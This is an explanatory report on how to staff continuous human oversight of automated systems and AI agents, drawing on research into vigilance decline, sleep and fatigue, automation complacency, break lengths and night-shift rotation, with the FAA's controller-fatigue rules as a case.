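# Scheduling continuous human oversight of automated and AI systems under fatigue limits

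## What does round-the-clock oversight ask of a person?

Human oversight of an automated or AI system means that people monitor the system and have the ability and authority to intervene when it goes wrong. Some of these systems run day and night, including driverless metro lines, chemical plants, hospital bedside monitors and, more recently, AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little human help. An employer who wants continuous oversight of such a system has to staff it with people who tire, sleep and go home. Psychologists have studied how long periods of monitoring affect people since the 1940s, and sleep researchers have added findings on night work, naps and lost sleep.

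In a roster, a *post* is one monitoring position that somebody must occupy, whoever is on duty. A *watch* is one unbroken period of monitoring between breaks. A *shift* is the whole period of duty, which may contain several watches.

### Watching, answering and standing by

"Oversight" covers at least three jobs, and they go wrong in different ways.

One task is watching a display for rare events. The classic example is a radar operator who watches a screen for hours for a faint echo that may never come, with nothing to signal when to look harder. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* recounts that Norman Mackworth began the systematic study of this work during the Second World War, after he saw radar operators detect less the longer they monitored. Researchers call this fall in detection, or slowing of response, the *vigilance decrement*. *Advances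 in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) describes the monitoring of automated transit networks and industrial systems as similar modern work.

In the second job, the machine does the searching and the person works through an *alert queue*, a list of warnings or approval requests. For example, a programmer may have to approve each risky command before an AI coding agent runs it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) imagines one programmer who gets five requests a day and another who gets five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second programmer is clicking "approve" out of habit and lets a malicious command through with the rest. The numbers are hypothetical, but developers describe the same problem in their own products. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both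 identify "approval fatigue" as a core weakness of asking users to confirm each action.

A person who is *on call* is away from the post for most of the night, possibly asleep, but must respond when a person or a system pages her. For example, an engineer at home might be woken by her phone at 3.40 a.m. because a pressure reading at the plant has drifted, and have a few minutes to decide whether to shut the process down. In *Trait Interindividual Differences in the Magnitude of Subjective Sleepiness from Sleep Inertia*, Lundholm, Honn and colleagues (2021) single out on-call work because it can require people to act straight after waking.

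One person may do all three in a single night. A schedule that suits the radar operator by shortening long watches can still be bad for the engineer, who doesn't keep long watches.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

For any of these people, a *hit* is a real problem that they report, a *miss* is a real problem that they let pass, and a *false alarm* is a report when nothing was wrong. For the programmer with the approval queue, a miss is a harmful command that he approves, and a false alarm is a harmless one that he blocks.

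Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that a watcher's hits can fall for two different reasons: she may be less able to tell real problems from harmless events, or less willing to report a problem. Much of the older research measured only hits, which can't separate the two. The paper uses signal detection theory, a standard account of decisions under uncertainty. Each event gives the watcher some amount of evidence that a problem is present. Real problems give more evidence on average than harmless events do, but the amounts overlap. The distance between the two averages is the watcher's *sensitivity*, written d′, and the amount of evidence she requires before she reports a problem is her *criterion*.

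Suppose, for example, that 100 real problems and 1,000 harmless events cross a screen. A real post would see far fewer problems, but these numbers keep the arithmetic easy. If the evidence for each kind of event follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and k is the criterion measured from the average harmless event, then the hit rate is Φ(d′ − k) and the false-alarm rate is Φ(−k), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A fresh watcher with d′ = 2.5 and k = 1.65 scores 80 hits and 50 false alarms.

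| Watcher | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh (d′ = 2.5, k = 1.65) | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Less sensitive (d′ = 1.5, k = 1.15) | 64 | 36 | 125 |
| Less willing to report (d′ = 2.5, k = 2.15) | 64 | 36 | 16 |
| As good as fresh, but not attending for a fifth of the time | 64 | 36 | 40 |

(In the second row k falls because the watcher keeps her criterion at the same distance from the midpoint between the two curves.)

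The last three watchers miss the same number of problems. The one who has lost sensitivity also sends her colleagues false alarms, so somebody will probably notice. But the one who has become reluctant to report raises few alarms of any kind, which to a supervisor looks a lot like a night with few problems.

Researchers can also misread the results of the inattentive watcher in the last row. With the usual formula, her 64 hits and 40 false alarms give a d′ of about 2.1, an apparent loss of sensitivity, although she sees as well as ever when she is looking. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of experiments, Klein and Feltmate (2025) point out that periods of inattention like hers are hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

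The review's most consistent result is that watchers adopt a stricter criterion, meaning they become more reluctant to report a signal. Loss of sensitivity is disputed. A 1995 meta-analysis that Klein and Feltmate describe found it in most of 138 experimental conditions, but in many vigilance tasks people make almost no false alarms even at the start. Because that number has almost no room to fall, a watcher who has only become more cautious will look as if she has lost sensitivity. McCarley and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, tried to avoid this problem by having 356 people judge the spacing of small paired probes at 40 trials a minute, a pace chosen to encourage sensitivity losses. They found strong evidence for a stricter criterion and more mental lapses, and strong evidence against a loss of sensitivity. That is one laboratory task, and Klein and Feltmate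 think it would be a mistake to rule out sensitivity loss everywhere. Still, reluctance and inattention seem more likely in most monitoring work.

One explanation for the reluctance is that people seem to begin a session overestimating how often problems occur, then report fewer as they learn the actual rate. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 published studies that supports this. This pattern should worry anyone who oversees a reliable machine, because a watcher on a post where real problems turn up once a month will learn to expect none.

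### Where the tiredness comes from

ICAO's *Cabin Crew Fatigue Management*, guidance from the United Nations aviation agency, defines fatigue as reduced mental or physical capability resulting from sleep loss, extended wakefulness, circadian phase (the time on the body's internal clock), or workload. For scheduling, it helps to consider these four sources separately because each builds up and clears at its own pace.

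Fatigue from *time on task* builds fastest, within a single watch, and a break relieves it. Fatigue from *hours awake* starts building when a person gets up, and only sleep relieves it. *Accumulated sleep loss* carries over from earlier days, so a watcher who has slept five hours a night all week starts her shift worse off than a rested colleague who got up at the same time. *Body-clock phase* follows a cycle of about 24 hours whatever the person has been doing, and alertness is lowest during the *circadian low*, roughly 2 to 6 a.m. by that clock. The distinction between sleep pressure and the body clock comes from the two-process model of sleep, whose origins Borbély (2022) retraces in *The two‐process model of sleep regulation*.

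In ordinary life these sources are hard to separate, because most people who are awake at 4 a.m. have also been up for a long time. Researchers separate them with a gruelling schedule. In *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance*, Bermudez, Klerman and colleagues (2016) kept 17 healthy young adults in a laboratory through twelve "days" of 42.85 hours each. The body clock cannot adjust to a day that long, so it drifts against the imposed schedule, and the same person is tested at many combinations of body-clock time and hours awake. Eight of the volunteers had one hour in bed for every two awake, the same proportion as a normal night. The other nine had one for every 3.3, equivalent to about five and a half hours in 24, which added accumulated sleep loss.

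Similar effects appear outside the laboratory. In *The role of circadian phase in sleep and performance*, a study of crews who spent the winter in Antarctica, scores on two memory tests fell the longer crew members had been awake and were also lower during the biological night.

These sources of fatigue interact, however. Working at a bad time of day impairs people much more if they have been awake since the previous morning. *Human data at odds in confirmation of the two-process model* (Dijk, 2026) reviews experiments in which performance at 6 a.m. held up fairly well in people who had been awake for 5 to 10 hours but was very poor in those who had been awake for 20 to 25.

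Suppose two people are working a shift from 8 p.m. to 6 a.m., and it is now 4 a.m. The first got up at 7 the previous morning, as people often do before a first night shift, and has been awake for 21 hours. The second slept through the afternoon, got up at 6.30 p.m. and has been awake for nine and a half. Their rosters are identical and both are in the circadian low, but on Dijk's account the first is in far worse shape. If she has also been watching the screen since 2.30, a break will relieve the fatigue from those ninety minutes but not from the 21 hours awake.

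### The minutes after waking

*Sleep inertia* is the grogginess and impaired performance people experience just after waking. It affects reaction time, decision-making and problem-solving, and is worst immediately on waking, according to *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings*. *Exercising Caution Upon Waking* gives the usual recovery time as 15 to 30 minutes, though in some studies performance took two hours to stabilize.

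Grogginess after waking is worse when people wake near the low point of the body clock (about 3 to 5 a.m. for someone who normally sleeps from 11 to 7), wake from deep sleep, or are already short of sleep. All three may well have applied to the engineer whose phone rang at 3.40. Lundholm and colleagues kept 20 healthy adults awake for 36 hours on three separate occasions and found that some reliably felt sleepier than others on waking. Participants rated only how they felt, so the results do not show who would have made worse decisions.

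A watcher who naps during her break faces a smaller version of the same problem. The nap reduces her need for sleep, but she should not resume monitoring immediately after waking.

### Why a rested watcher may still not look

*Automation complacency* is reduced checking of a system that is usually right. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence of how it harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant routine were substantially worse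 than the others at noticing its failures. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very well regardless of the routine's reliability.

Tiredness cannot account for that pattern, because the two groups had been working for equally long. They differed in whether the automation's record gave them a reason to keep checking, and the effect appeared only when other work competed for their attention. More sleep would not change either condition. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the later studies and found that complacency affected experts as well as novices and that simple practice did not cure it. They found much the same for *automation bias*, in which people act on a decision aid's wrong advice or overlook a problem that it failed to flag. Training and instructions did not prevent it.

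Sleepy people are not always more complacent, since someone who knows she is tired may check more carefully to make up for it. But fatigue and over-trust can easily occur in the same session. In *The Impact Of Automation Reliability And Operator Fatigue On Performance And Reliance*, 131 people supervised several simulated drones for two hours with the help of a decision aid, and both their engagement and their performance declined as the mission went on. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes two problems in overseeing AI agents. Repeated approval requests wear down a reviewer's scrutiny, while automation bias leads her to stop keeping an independent understanding of the task. Shorter watches might help with the first problem, but the second would require the employer to change the job, for example by taking away other tasks that compete with monitoring.

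### What an employer can schedule

Of the scheduling choices, watch length most directly affects time on task, and therefore how silent and inattentive people become. It is also the easiest to change, provided someone is free to take over.

Someone who gets up at 7 a.m. and works a night shift ending at 7 the next morning will have been awake for 24 hours, whether the shift lasts eight hours or twelve. The twelve-hour shift does more harm because it adds time on duty and leaves 12 hours instead of 16 to travel, eat and sleep before the next one.

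For night cover, an employer can keep someone awake on shift, page someone who is asleep, or pass the work to colleagues in a time zone where it is day. A person kept awake works against their body clock, and a person woken by a page has to work through sleep inertia. Passing the work to another time zone avoids both problems but requires a *handover*, the transfer of information and responsibility from one team to the next.

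Staffing levels determine whether people can take breaks and how many systems, patients or vehicles each person has to supervise. Extra staff can also let two people monitor the same screen, though each may rely on the other to watch it, which psychologists call *social loafing*.

Employers can sometimes reschedule the work instead of changing workers' hours. A hospital must treat cardiac emergencies whenever they happen, but a plant can often delay a risky restart until morning, and a company that runs AI agents overnight can hold actions that need human approval until the reviewer has slept.

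## How long can one person watch without a break?

One person can watch for about half an hour if the screen is dull and the signal appears only briefly. People can watch for longer in some other kinds of monitoring. The half-hour figure goes back to Norman Mackworth's radar research, and his test was unusual enough that an employer should know what it involved before using the figure to set a roster.

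### Mackworth's clock

The research was prompted by the lapses of airborne radar operators hunting U-boats, who were well trained and highly motivated. As Shalev explains in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Mackworth reduced their job to watching a six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white surface one step a second. Participants had to report when the pointer skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or in one movement out of a hundred.

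*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies review written with tank crews in mind, reports that when participants watched for two hours, their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly until the end. Participants who rested for half an hour between two half-hour watches recovered fully. This is the classic evidence for breaks, but the break was as long as each watch, so it doesn't show whether five minutes would have been enough.

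In another version, participants watched the clock for two hours while also waiting for instructions by telephone. Waiting made them worse at the clock overall. But when the only message came an hour in, urging them to try harder, they suddenly caught many more skips. So people who had been missing skips could still see them, which fits later evidence that watchers mostly become reluctant or inattentive.

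Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, tried to plot the results of 37 studies of simple visual signals together. For signals that stayed still, such as a spot of light, performance fell quickly but only slightly, and the decline was essentially complete in about 35 minutes. Moving signals, such as the pointer on Mackworth's clock, produced larger declines, and Teichner attributed the difference to eye fatigue. He was also highly critical of the studies, none of which met his original standards. Most gave people very little practice, and many averaged results over 10 to 30 minutes at a time, which hides the period when performance changes fastest.

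A later analysis by Teichner, cited by the National Academies, found that at least half of the final loss in performance occurs in the first 15 minutes. Most of the decline has happened by half an hour. A half-hour limit can't prevent it, but it keeps the watcher from working the next hour and a half at a reduced level.

### What makes the decline steeper

The strongest influence seems to be the *event rate*, the number of things the watcher has to inspect per minute, nearly all of them harmless. At a high event rate, people detect a smaller share of the real problems, and their detection declines more steeply over time. This holds even when experimenters keep the proportion of real problems the same, so the effect isn't just due to problems being rarer among the events.

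Regular timing also helps. If something needs checking exactly every 12 seconds, the watcher can rest for most of that time. When Scerbo and colleagues made the timing unpredictable, people had to look continuously and did worse. Short, unscheduled rests between checks appear to help people keep watching.

When signals are rare, people miss a larger share of them and respond more slowly throughout the watch, which is different from declining faster as the watch goes on. People who train on frequent signals do better later, even when signals become rare, so employers may benefit from training watchers on a busy simulator before assigning them to a quiet post.

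Memory load is more serious because it can affect what people can detect as well as what they are willing to report. The National Academies conclude that true losses of sensitivity occur only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals, fast events or a lot to remember. An operator who must remember the pressure from an hour ago to compare it with the current reading has a harder job than one who can see both on a graph. Giving the first operator a graph might help her more than a shorter watch would.

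The evidence on how complexity affects the decline in performance is conflicting. In one experiment by Jerison, the performance of people monitoring three displays at once declined from the first signal. Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline. However, their participants missed many signals, and a watcher whose performance is steady because it was poor from the start is of little use.

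### Do baggage screeners decline too?

Airport security officers who X-ray cabin bags are among the few watchers whose performance employers routinely measure. Airports use *threat image projection*, software that inserts a picture of a weapon or other banned item into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and records whether the officer reports it. This gives a hit rate for ordinary working days.

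Meuter and Lacherez (2016) used these records to study sessions of up to 30 minutes. When images arrived slowly, the hit rate stayed level. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. Misses therefore rose from 6 in 100 to 13, with most of the increase in the last ten minutes.

In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) gave professional screeners an hour of simulated work. One group took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening, and the other worked straight through. Performance did not drop in either group, but the people without breaks reported more distress. Chavaillaz and colleagues (2019) tested novices with 10-minute breaks, 5-minute breaks or breaks whenever they liked, and found that detection was equally good under all three arrangements.

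These experiments don't show that breaks are useless. In the 2020 experiment, performance didn't decline, so there was nothing for a break to repair. One image in eight contained a target, a much higher rate than at a real checkpoint. The 2019 experiment had no group that went without breaks, so it can't show whether all three arrangements worked or none did.

In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) then tried longer sessions at a working airport. They randomly assigned screeners to two groups and analysed those who completed at least eight sessions: 22 who could screen for up to an hour and 19 who kept to about 20 minutes. Both groups worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint. Over 18 weeks they inspected 436,512 images in 2,376 sessions.

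The two groups caught almost the same share of fake threats, 85.5% with long sessions and 85.7% with short ones. Within the long sessions, the hit rate held steady when the workload was low or average. It fell over time when images came fast, as in the earlier study, but only 15% of the images came at that pace. Screeners also decided faster and sent slightly fewer bags for a hand search as a session went on. Buser and colleagues think people were saving effort, an explanation they take from Rubinstein's *dynamic-allocation resource theory*. On this theory, a watcher who expects a long session speeds up and says "nothing there" more readily while still able to search.

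The result is impressive, but it covers sessions of "up to an hour", and the average long session lasted 35 minutes. Screeners could stop when they felt tired, and they recorded doing so in 129 sessions, so the figures for the later minutes come partly from people who felt fine. In a survey at the end, fifteen screeners said that, on average, carrying on became difficult after about 39 minutes and that about 32 minutes was ideal. Differences between screeners accounted for 5.5 times as much of the explained variation in hits as time on task, workload, time of day and date combined.

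Screening also differs from watching Mackworth's clock in ways that probably help the screener. Every bag requires an answer (as do approval prompts from AI agents), and the screener has up to 20 seconds to give it. She also sees roughly five fake threats per session and gets immediate feedback on them. An operator watching a stable chemical process may go weeks without practice problems or feedback. The study also doesn't cover nights, since all the analysed sessions fell between 4 a.m. and 8 p.m.

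### Four hours with almost nothing to do

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) offers a better comparison for the quieter kind of post. In its experiment, people supervised simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours, and the system needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), a master's thesis that Cummings supervised, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

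Thirty-nine people took part, three at a time, in a mock command centre, and 30 produced usable data. Each supervised four vehicles that searched a map for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. Software did most of the planning. There were only four targets to find, with one becoming available each hour. Participants could bring books and phones, and each had a second screen with internet access. They could talk to one another, although they had no shared task.

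The required work took up less than 2% of the session. People made extra work for themselves by ordering more searches and revising plans that didn't need it, which raised their busy time to about 11%. Hart coded videos of the sessions and found that people gave the task their undivided attention for 34% of the time. For another 22% they had their eyes on the screen while doing something else, such as eating, and for the remaining 44% their attention was entirely elsewhere. One person slept for nearly half an hour. Undivided attention fell from the first hour to the third and then levelled off.

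Their results were better than those figures suggest. More than a third of participants destroyed every hostile target, though five destroyed none. The winner focused only on the task for 75% of the session. The runner-up was distracted for over a third of it, mostly by a two-hour political argument, but he looked back at his screen about 42 times an hour during the argument. Cummings and colleagues also report that people generally responded faster to the system's prompts over the four hours, even as their attention drifted.

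Forty-two looks an hour is one every 86 seconds. That is often enough to catch a problem that stays on the screen for ten minutes, but too seldom to reliably catch one that lasts a second, like the skips in Mackworth's clock test. This seems to explain much of the apparent conflict between that test and the vehicle study. An employer should therefore find out how long a problem stays visible, and how long the watcher then has to act, before deciding how long a watch should be. Sometimes it is easier to change the display so that warnings stay up until somebody acknowledges them.

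I would not take the runner-up as a model employee, however.

Undivided attention correlated fairly weakly with performance across all participants (a correlation of 0.37, p = 0.056), and one man's good performance in a single session can't establish that glancing is safe. No participant had scheduled relief, so people rotating every half hour might have outperformed all of them.

### Where the 20-minute rule comes from

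EU law lets a baggage screener review X-ray images continuously for up to 20 minutes, after which the screener must take a 10-minute break or rotate to a different task. The 20-minute limit does not seem to come from studies of baggage screening. It is believed to come from vigilance research like Mackworth's, but the best source Buser and colleagues could offer for its origin was a conversation with an airport security expert.

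They favour 30 or 40 minutes, if trials at other airports and at ordinary checkpoints give similar results. CASRA (2023), a security research organisation that Schwaninger chairs, adds in its newsletter the condition that officers must be able to stop early when their concentration wanes. Without that condition, the proposal goes beyond what the field study tested.

The rule is still defensible for busy periods. In both sets of airport records, hits fell over time when images came fast, and in Meuter and Lacherez's data most of the fall came after minute 20. A limit of 20 minutes at busy times and about 30 otherwise would fit the evidence better than a single limit, though supervisors would find it harder to run.

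The UK also limits how long an air traffic controller may stay in position. An employer shouldn't apply that limit to someone watching a quiet process, because a controller handling traffic is constantly talking to pilots and directing aircraft. The clock test and the baggage studies didn't measure work like that, so they can't justify a limit for controllers.

### A rotation for a dull post

Suppose one screen needs a watcher throughout an eight-hour day shift, and problems appear on it only briefly. Suppose too that the detection rate falls steadily by 5 percentage points in the first 15 minutes and by another 5 by minute 35, then levels off, and that every break restores the watcher completely. These are round numbers based on the laboratory curve.

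| Length of each watch | Average loss over the watch | Changes of watcher in eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 3.3 points | 23 |
| 30 minutes | 4.7 points | 15 |
| 60 minutes | 7.3 points | 7 |
| 120 minutes | 8.6 points | 3 |

Cutting a two-hour watch to one hour helps little, because the watcher's performance stops declining by minute 35 either way. Cutting it to half an hour helps about twice as much. Twenty-minute watches help slightly more, but they add eight changes of watcher, and information can be lost at each change. Half an hour seems a sensible starting point, with 20 minutes for posts where events come fast.

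Two operators, Ana and Ben, could alternate 30-minute watches. Ana watches from 9.00 to 9.30. Ben returns at 9.25, reads the log and looks at the screen with her, then takes over at 9.30. Ana rests for 15 minutes, spends 10 minutes on active work such as walking round the equipment, and returns at 9.55 for the next change. Each watches for four hours of an eight-hour shift, and somebody else has to cover illness and longer meals, which adds to the staffing cost. Either can ask for relief early, because people differ so much in how long they can watch attentively.

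Ana's 15 minutes count as rest only if Ben has full responsibility for the screen. The people who read books in the vehicle study were not on a break, because they still had to supervise the vehicles. Ana shouldn't have to listen for a phone either. Mackworth's participants did worse while they waited for a call. They were working at the time, but waiting for a call probably spoils a rest too.

The person watching also needs a break from monitoring altogether. The EU rule accepts a different task in place of a break, which makes sense if a screener searches bags by hand but much less sense if she moves to another display. Scrolling on a phone for fifteen minutes doesn't rest her eyes either, even though it gives her something else to think about.

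The break length is the weakest part of the plan. Mackworth showed full recovery after 30 minutes, but Ana has only 25 minutes away from the screen before she returns for the changeover. The experiments with 5- and 10-minute breaks can't show how quickly a tired watcher recovers. An employer who wants to shorten the time away should therefore test it on the actual post, for example by inserting harmless practice problems and comparing how many of them watchers catch before and after a break.

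## How much worse is monitoring at night?

Workers suffer about a third more injuries on night shifts than on morning shifts. Employers staffing a post overnight usually have to start from that figure because researchers have counted injuries far more often than missed alerts, though the two measures are rather different.

### Injuries by shift and by night

The figure is a *relative risk*, the rate in one group divided by the rate in another. If 100,000 morning shifts produced 50 injuries and 100,000 night shifts produced 68, the relative risk of nights would be 68/50, or 1.36. That is the pooled estimate in the 2017 update of the Risk Index, a model that predicts injury risk from a work schedule. The update combined 29 studies, 14 of which covered night shifts, and the 95% confidence interval for nights was 1.15 to 1.60. For afternoon shifts the estimate was 1.12, with an interval of 0.76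 to 1.64, so afternoons may be no riskier than mornings.

Risk also seems to rise over successive night shifts, as Folkard and Tucker (2003) concluded in *Shift work, safety and productivity*. In the 2017 update, the fourth night in a row carried 1.36 times the risk of the first (interval 1.14 to 1.62). For mornings the ratio was 1.09, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

Multiplying the two figures of 1.36, which would make a fourth night 85% riskier than a morning, counts some of the risk twice because the average for night shifts already includes third and fourth nights.

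Breaks may affect risk as much as the time of day does. The update found that a worker who has gone 90 to 119 minutes without a break has 1.62 times the injury risk of one in the first half hour. Only three studies contributed to that estimate, and its interval starts at 1.00. But an employer who cuts relief breaks at night because fewer people are on duty could add as much risk as night work itself does. Folkard and Tucker similarly suggest that a long night shift with frequent breaks might be safer than a shorter one.

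### From injuries to missed alerts

Injury records leave out most of the failures that matter in monitoring. A half-asleep nurse may cut herself or fall, but a control-room operator in that state is sitting in a chair and misses an alarm, and if anybody gets hurt, it is probably someone else.

Day and night shifts also differ in ways that complicate the comparison. Factories often schedule their longer, safer production runs at night, which would make night work look safer than it is. Staffing and supervision differ too. Some of the studies tried to correct for such differences, but those corrections don't convert an injury rate into a detection rate. The fresh watcher in this report's first example missed 20 problems in 100. A 36% increase would make that 27, but this figure isn't reliable enough for a safety case, because her misses at 4 a.m. could rise by much less or much more.

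### Operators' own ratings

Some sleepiness ratings come from work closer to that of a control room. Vieten, Arlinghaus and colleagues (2026), in *Work schedule characteristics and sleepiness*, pooled 48 studies that used the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate themselves from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). People rated themselves sleepier on night shifts than on day shifts, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Three of the studies followed people in jobs much like the oversight posts this report covers.

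| Operators | Night shift, first to last rating | Day shift, first to last rating |
|---|---|---|
| 12 control-room operators in a Swedish laboratory | 3.4 to 6.5 | 5.2 to 4.5 |
| 31 power-plant workers in Sweden | 3.8 to 6.1 | 4.7 to 4.1 |
| 60 petrochemical control-room operators in Iran | 1.7 to 5.1 | 3.1 to 2.1 |

All three groups felt more alert at the start of the night shift than at the start of the day shift. Across all the studies, sleepiness climbed until about the seventh hour of the night shift and then stayed high, while day shifts showed no consistent trend. A manager who checks on the crew at 11 p.m. will therefore learn very little about how alert it will be at 5 a.m.

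These are still self-reports. The scale does track brain activity and driving performance, but Vieten and colleagues note that reported sleepiness sometimes doesn't match reaction-time results, perhaps because motivated workers hide or overcome their tiredness. The airport screening study measured actual hit rates but did not cover nights. A plant that tests its watchers with practice problems by day would learn more about its own post by running the same test at 4 a.m. than from any of the pooled figures.

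### How many nights in a row?

Injury risk was higher by the fourth night, but sleepiness was lower. In Vieten and colleagues' analysis, workers were sleepiest on the first night and significantly less sleepy by the third and fourth. In one group of Swedish control-room operators, the sleepiness score fell from 6.4 on the first night to 5.4 on the fourth.

The injury studies don't all agree either. *Characteristics of working hours and the risk of occupational injuries* (Härmä, Koskinen and colleagues, 2020) studied over 18,000 injured Finnish hospital employees, comparing each person's schedule before the injury with their schedule at another time. Injury risk was higher in the shift after a night shift, but it did not rise with the number of night shifts in the preceding week.

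Both patterns could be real. Long hours awake probably explain why the first night feels so bad. On later nights people have slept more recently, but in the daytime, when sleep is usually shorter and less refreshing. They may also be comparing later nights with the first, which would make a fourth night feel better than it is. One experiment supports this suspicion. Shift workers who had just worked four to seven nights reacted more slowly at the start of a simulated night shift than those who had worked fewer, although both groups had slept about the same amount in the week before.

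Two or three nights in a row looks like the best compromise. Every single-night shift is a first night, with the extra hours awake that involves, while a run of five or six gives people more time to fall behind on sleep. The evidence for a limit of exactly three is thin, but risk in the updated Risk Index is highest beyond that point, and no result here suggests that longer runs are better for people who return to daytime life afterwards.

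### Permanent nights or rotation?

An employer could instead hire people to work only nights, in the hope that their body clocks adjust. In *Permanent night work and risk of injuries*, Nabe-Nielsen, Aagaard and colleagues (2026) found that such workers had fewer injuries than others, although they had expected more.

One study matched the payroll records of 192,711 Danish hospital employees to 87,185 hospital-treated injuries. Permanent night workers had 105 injuries per 1,000 person-years, and people who rotated through days, evenings and nights had 142. After adjustment for age, sex and type of job, the rotating group's rate was 37% higher. Permanent day workers had about the same adjusted rate as permanent night workers. Wagstaff and Sigstad Lie's review *Shift and night work and long working hours* (2011) had already suggested that working only nights might protect people somewhat.

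There are good reasons not to put everybody on permanent nights because of this result. People who sleep badly by day tend to leave night jobs, so those who stay are probably the ones who cope best. Nabe-Nielsen and colleagues cite an estimate that only 21% of permanent night workers adjust their body clocks enough to benefit. Their study also counted injuries on any day, at home or at work. Rotating staff averaged 0.7 night shifts a week and permanent night staff 3.4, so many of the rotating group's injuries must have had little to do with being awake at 4 a.m. The study can't show which group would be better at watching a screen at that hour.

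The contrast was weaker among nurses alone. Those who worked all three shifts had 20% more injuries than permanent night nurses, and the other schedules didn't clearly differ. Nabe-Nielsen and colleagues warn that moving all night work to permanent staff would not necessarily prevent injuries and might cause other harm to health, including breast cancer.

Permanent night shifts make sense for volunteers who sleep well by day. Employers should be reluctant to make anyone else work them, especially if a site in another time zone could cover those hours.

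### Which way to rotate, and how fast

In a *forward* rotation, each new shift starts later than the one before, from mornings to afternoons to nights. A *backward* rotation runs the other way. The usual argument for going forward is that most people find it easier to stay up late than to fall asleep early. A simpler reason is that it leaves more time off when the shift changes. In a backward rotation, a watcher who finishes an afternoon shift at 11 p.m. and starts a morning shift at 7 a.m. has eight hours to travel home, eat, sleep and travel back. In a forward rotation, she has 24 hours between a morning shift and the next day's afternoon shift.

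Forward rotation is probably better than backward rotation, but direction alone made little difference in the two studies in Vieten and colleagues' collection that allow a direct comparison. Italian nurses on a backward rotation rated their sleepiness on night shifts at 9.0, almost the top of the scale, against 6.9 for nurses on a forward rotation. But the backward group was also much sleepier on day shifts (7.0 against 5.4), so the groups may have differed in other ways. The increase in sleepiness from day to night shifts was only 0.4 of a point larger on the backward rotation. The same calculation gives 0.3 for 25 Bulgarian sound engineers.

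There is stronger evidence that the gap between shifts matters. Researchers call a gap of less than 11 hours a *quick return*, and earlier work on the same Danish hospital staff linked quick returns to more injuries. About a fifth of the three-shift workers' records included a quick return in the previous week, compared with a twentieth of the permanent night workers'. When Nabe-Nielsen and colleagues also adjusted for quick returns, long shifts and the other features of the previous week, the three-shift workers' excess risk fell from 37% to 25%. A good part of the harm from rotating shifts may therefore come from how close together employers schedule them.

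The best speed of rotation is harder to settle. If shifts change every two or three days, the body clock stays close to daytime, so every night shift remains difficult, but workers recover quickly. If shifts change every few weeks, the body clock partly adjusts to nights and then has to shift back. *How to schedule night shift work* (2020) points out that sleep loss and sleepiness depend on the schedule, but that studies testing whether these short-term effects cause the long-term health and safety risks are lacking. For a monitoring post, where one hour of poor attention can be enough to cause harm, rapid forward rotation with long gaps between shifts seems safer unless staff really do live on a night schedule.

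### The air traffic controllers

Just after midnight on 23 March 2011, two airliners landed at Reagan National Airport in Washington without clearance from the tower. Their pilots had radioed the tower and got no answer, because the only controller on duty, who was working his fourth overnight shift in a row, had fallen asleep.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, then added a second controller overnight at Reagan National and at other towers that had relied on one. A second controller can at least answer the radio and wake the first, whether or not two people detect more than one. Adding a controller didn't change the schedules that made controllers so tired. A bulletin from the controllers' union, NATCA (2016), describes a rule requiring nine hours off between shifts, including swaps and overtime. The rule applied only before day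 shifts, so it didn't protect controllers about to work overnight.

The FAA returned to the subject in December 2023, after logging 23 serious near misses at airports in about a year. Its administrator, Michael Whitaker, appointed three fatigue scientists, who published a 114-page report in April 2024. Robards, writing for the American Academy of Sleep Medicine, counts 58 opportunities in it to reduce fatigue. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *FAA addresses air traffic controller fatigue*, the panel's four urgent recommendations included 10 to 12 hours off before every shift and an end to the "2-2-1" rotation. In this backward rotation, a controller works two afternoons, two mornings and then a midnight shift, which is a first night, with short gaps between shifts and an earlier start each time the shift type changes.

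Whitaker acted on the rest periods at once. An FAA directive (2024) on 19 April required 10 hours off before any shift and 12 before a midnight shift, to take effect within 90 days. The union objected that there were too few controllers. It warned in The Spokesman-Review's *Report cites red flags for fatigue risk among air traffic controllers* that the rule would leave gaps in schedules and that mandatory overtime to fill them would make fatigue worse. Two weeks later, an FAA memo (2024) suspended the change while the two sides talked. The memo noted that controllers had already agreed their schedules and booked leave for the year.

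The July agreement (NATCA, 2024) went further than the April order. Controllers would get 10 hours off between shifts and 12 hours off both before and after a midnight shift, starting with the 2025 schedules. In January 2025 the FAA added these rules to its standing orders with the notice *Basic Watch Schedule* (2025).

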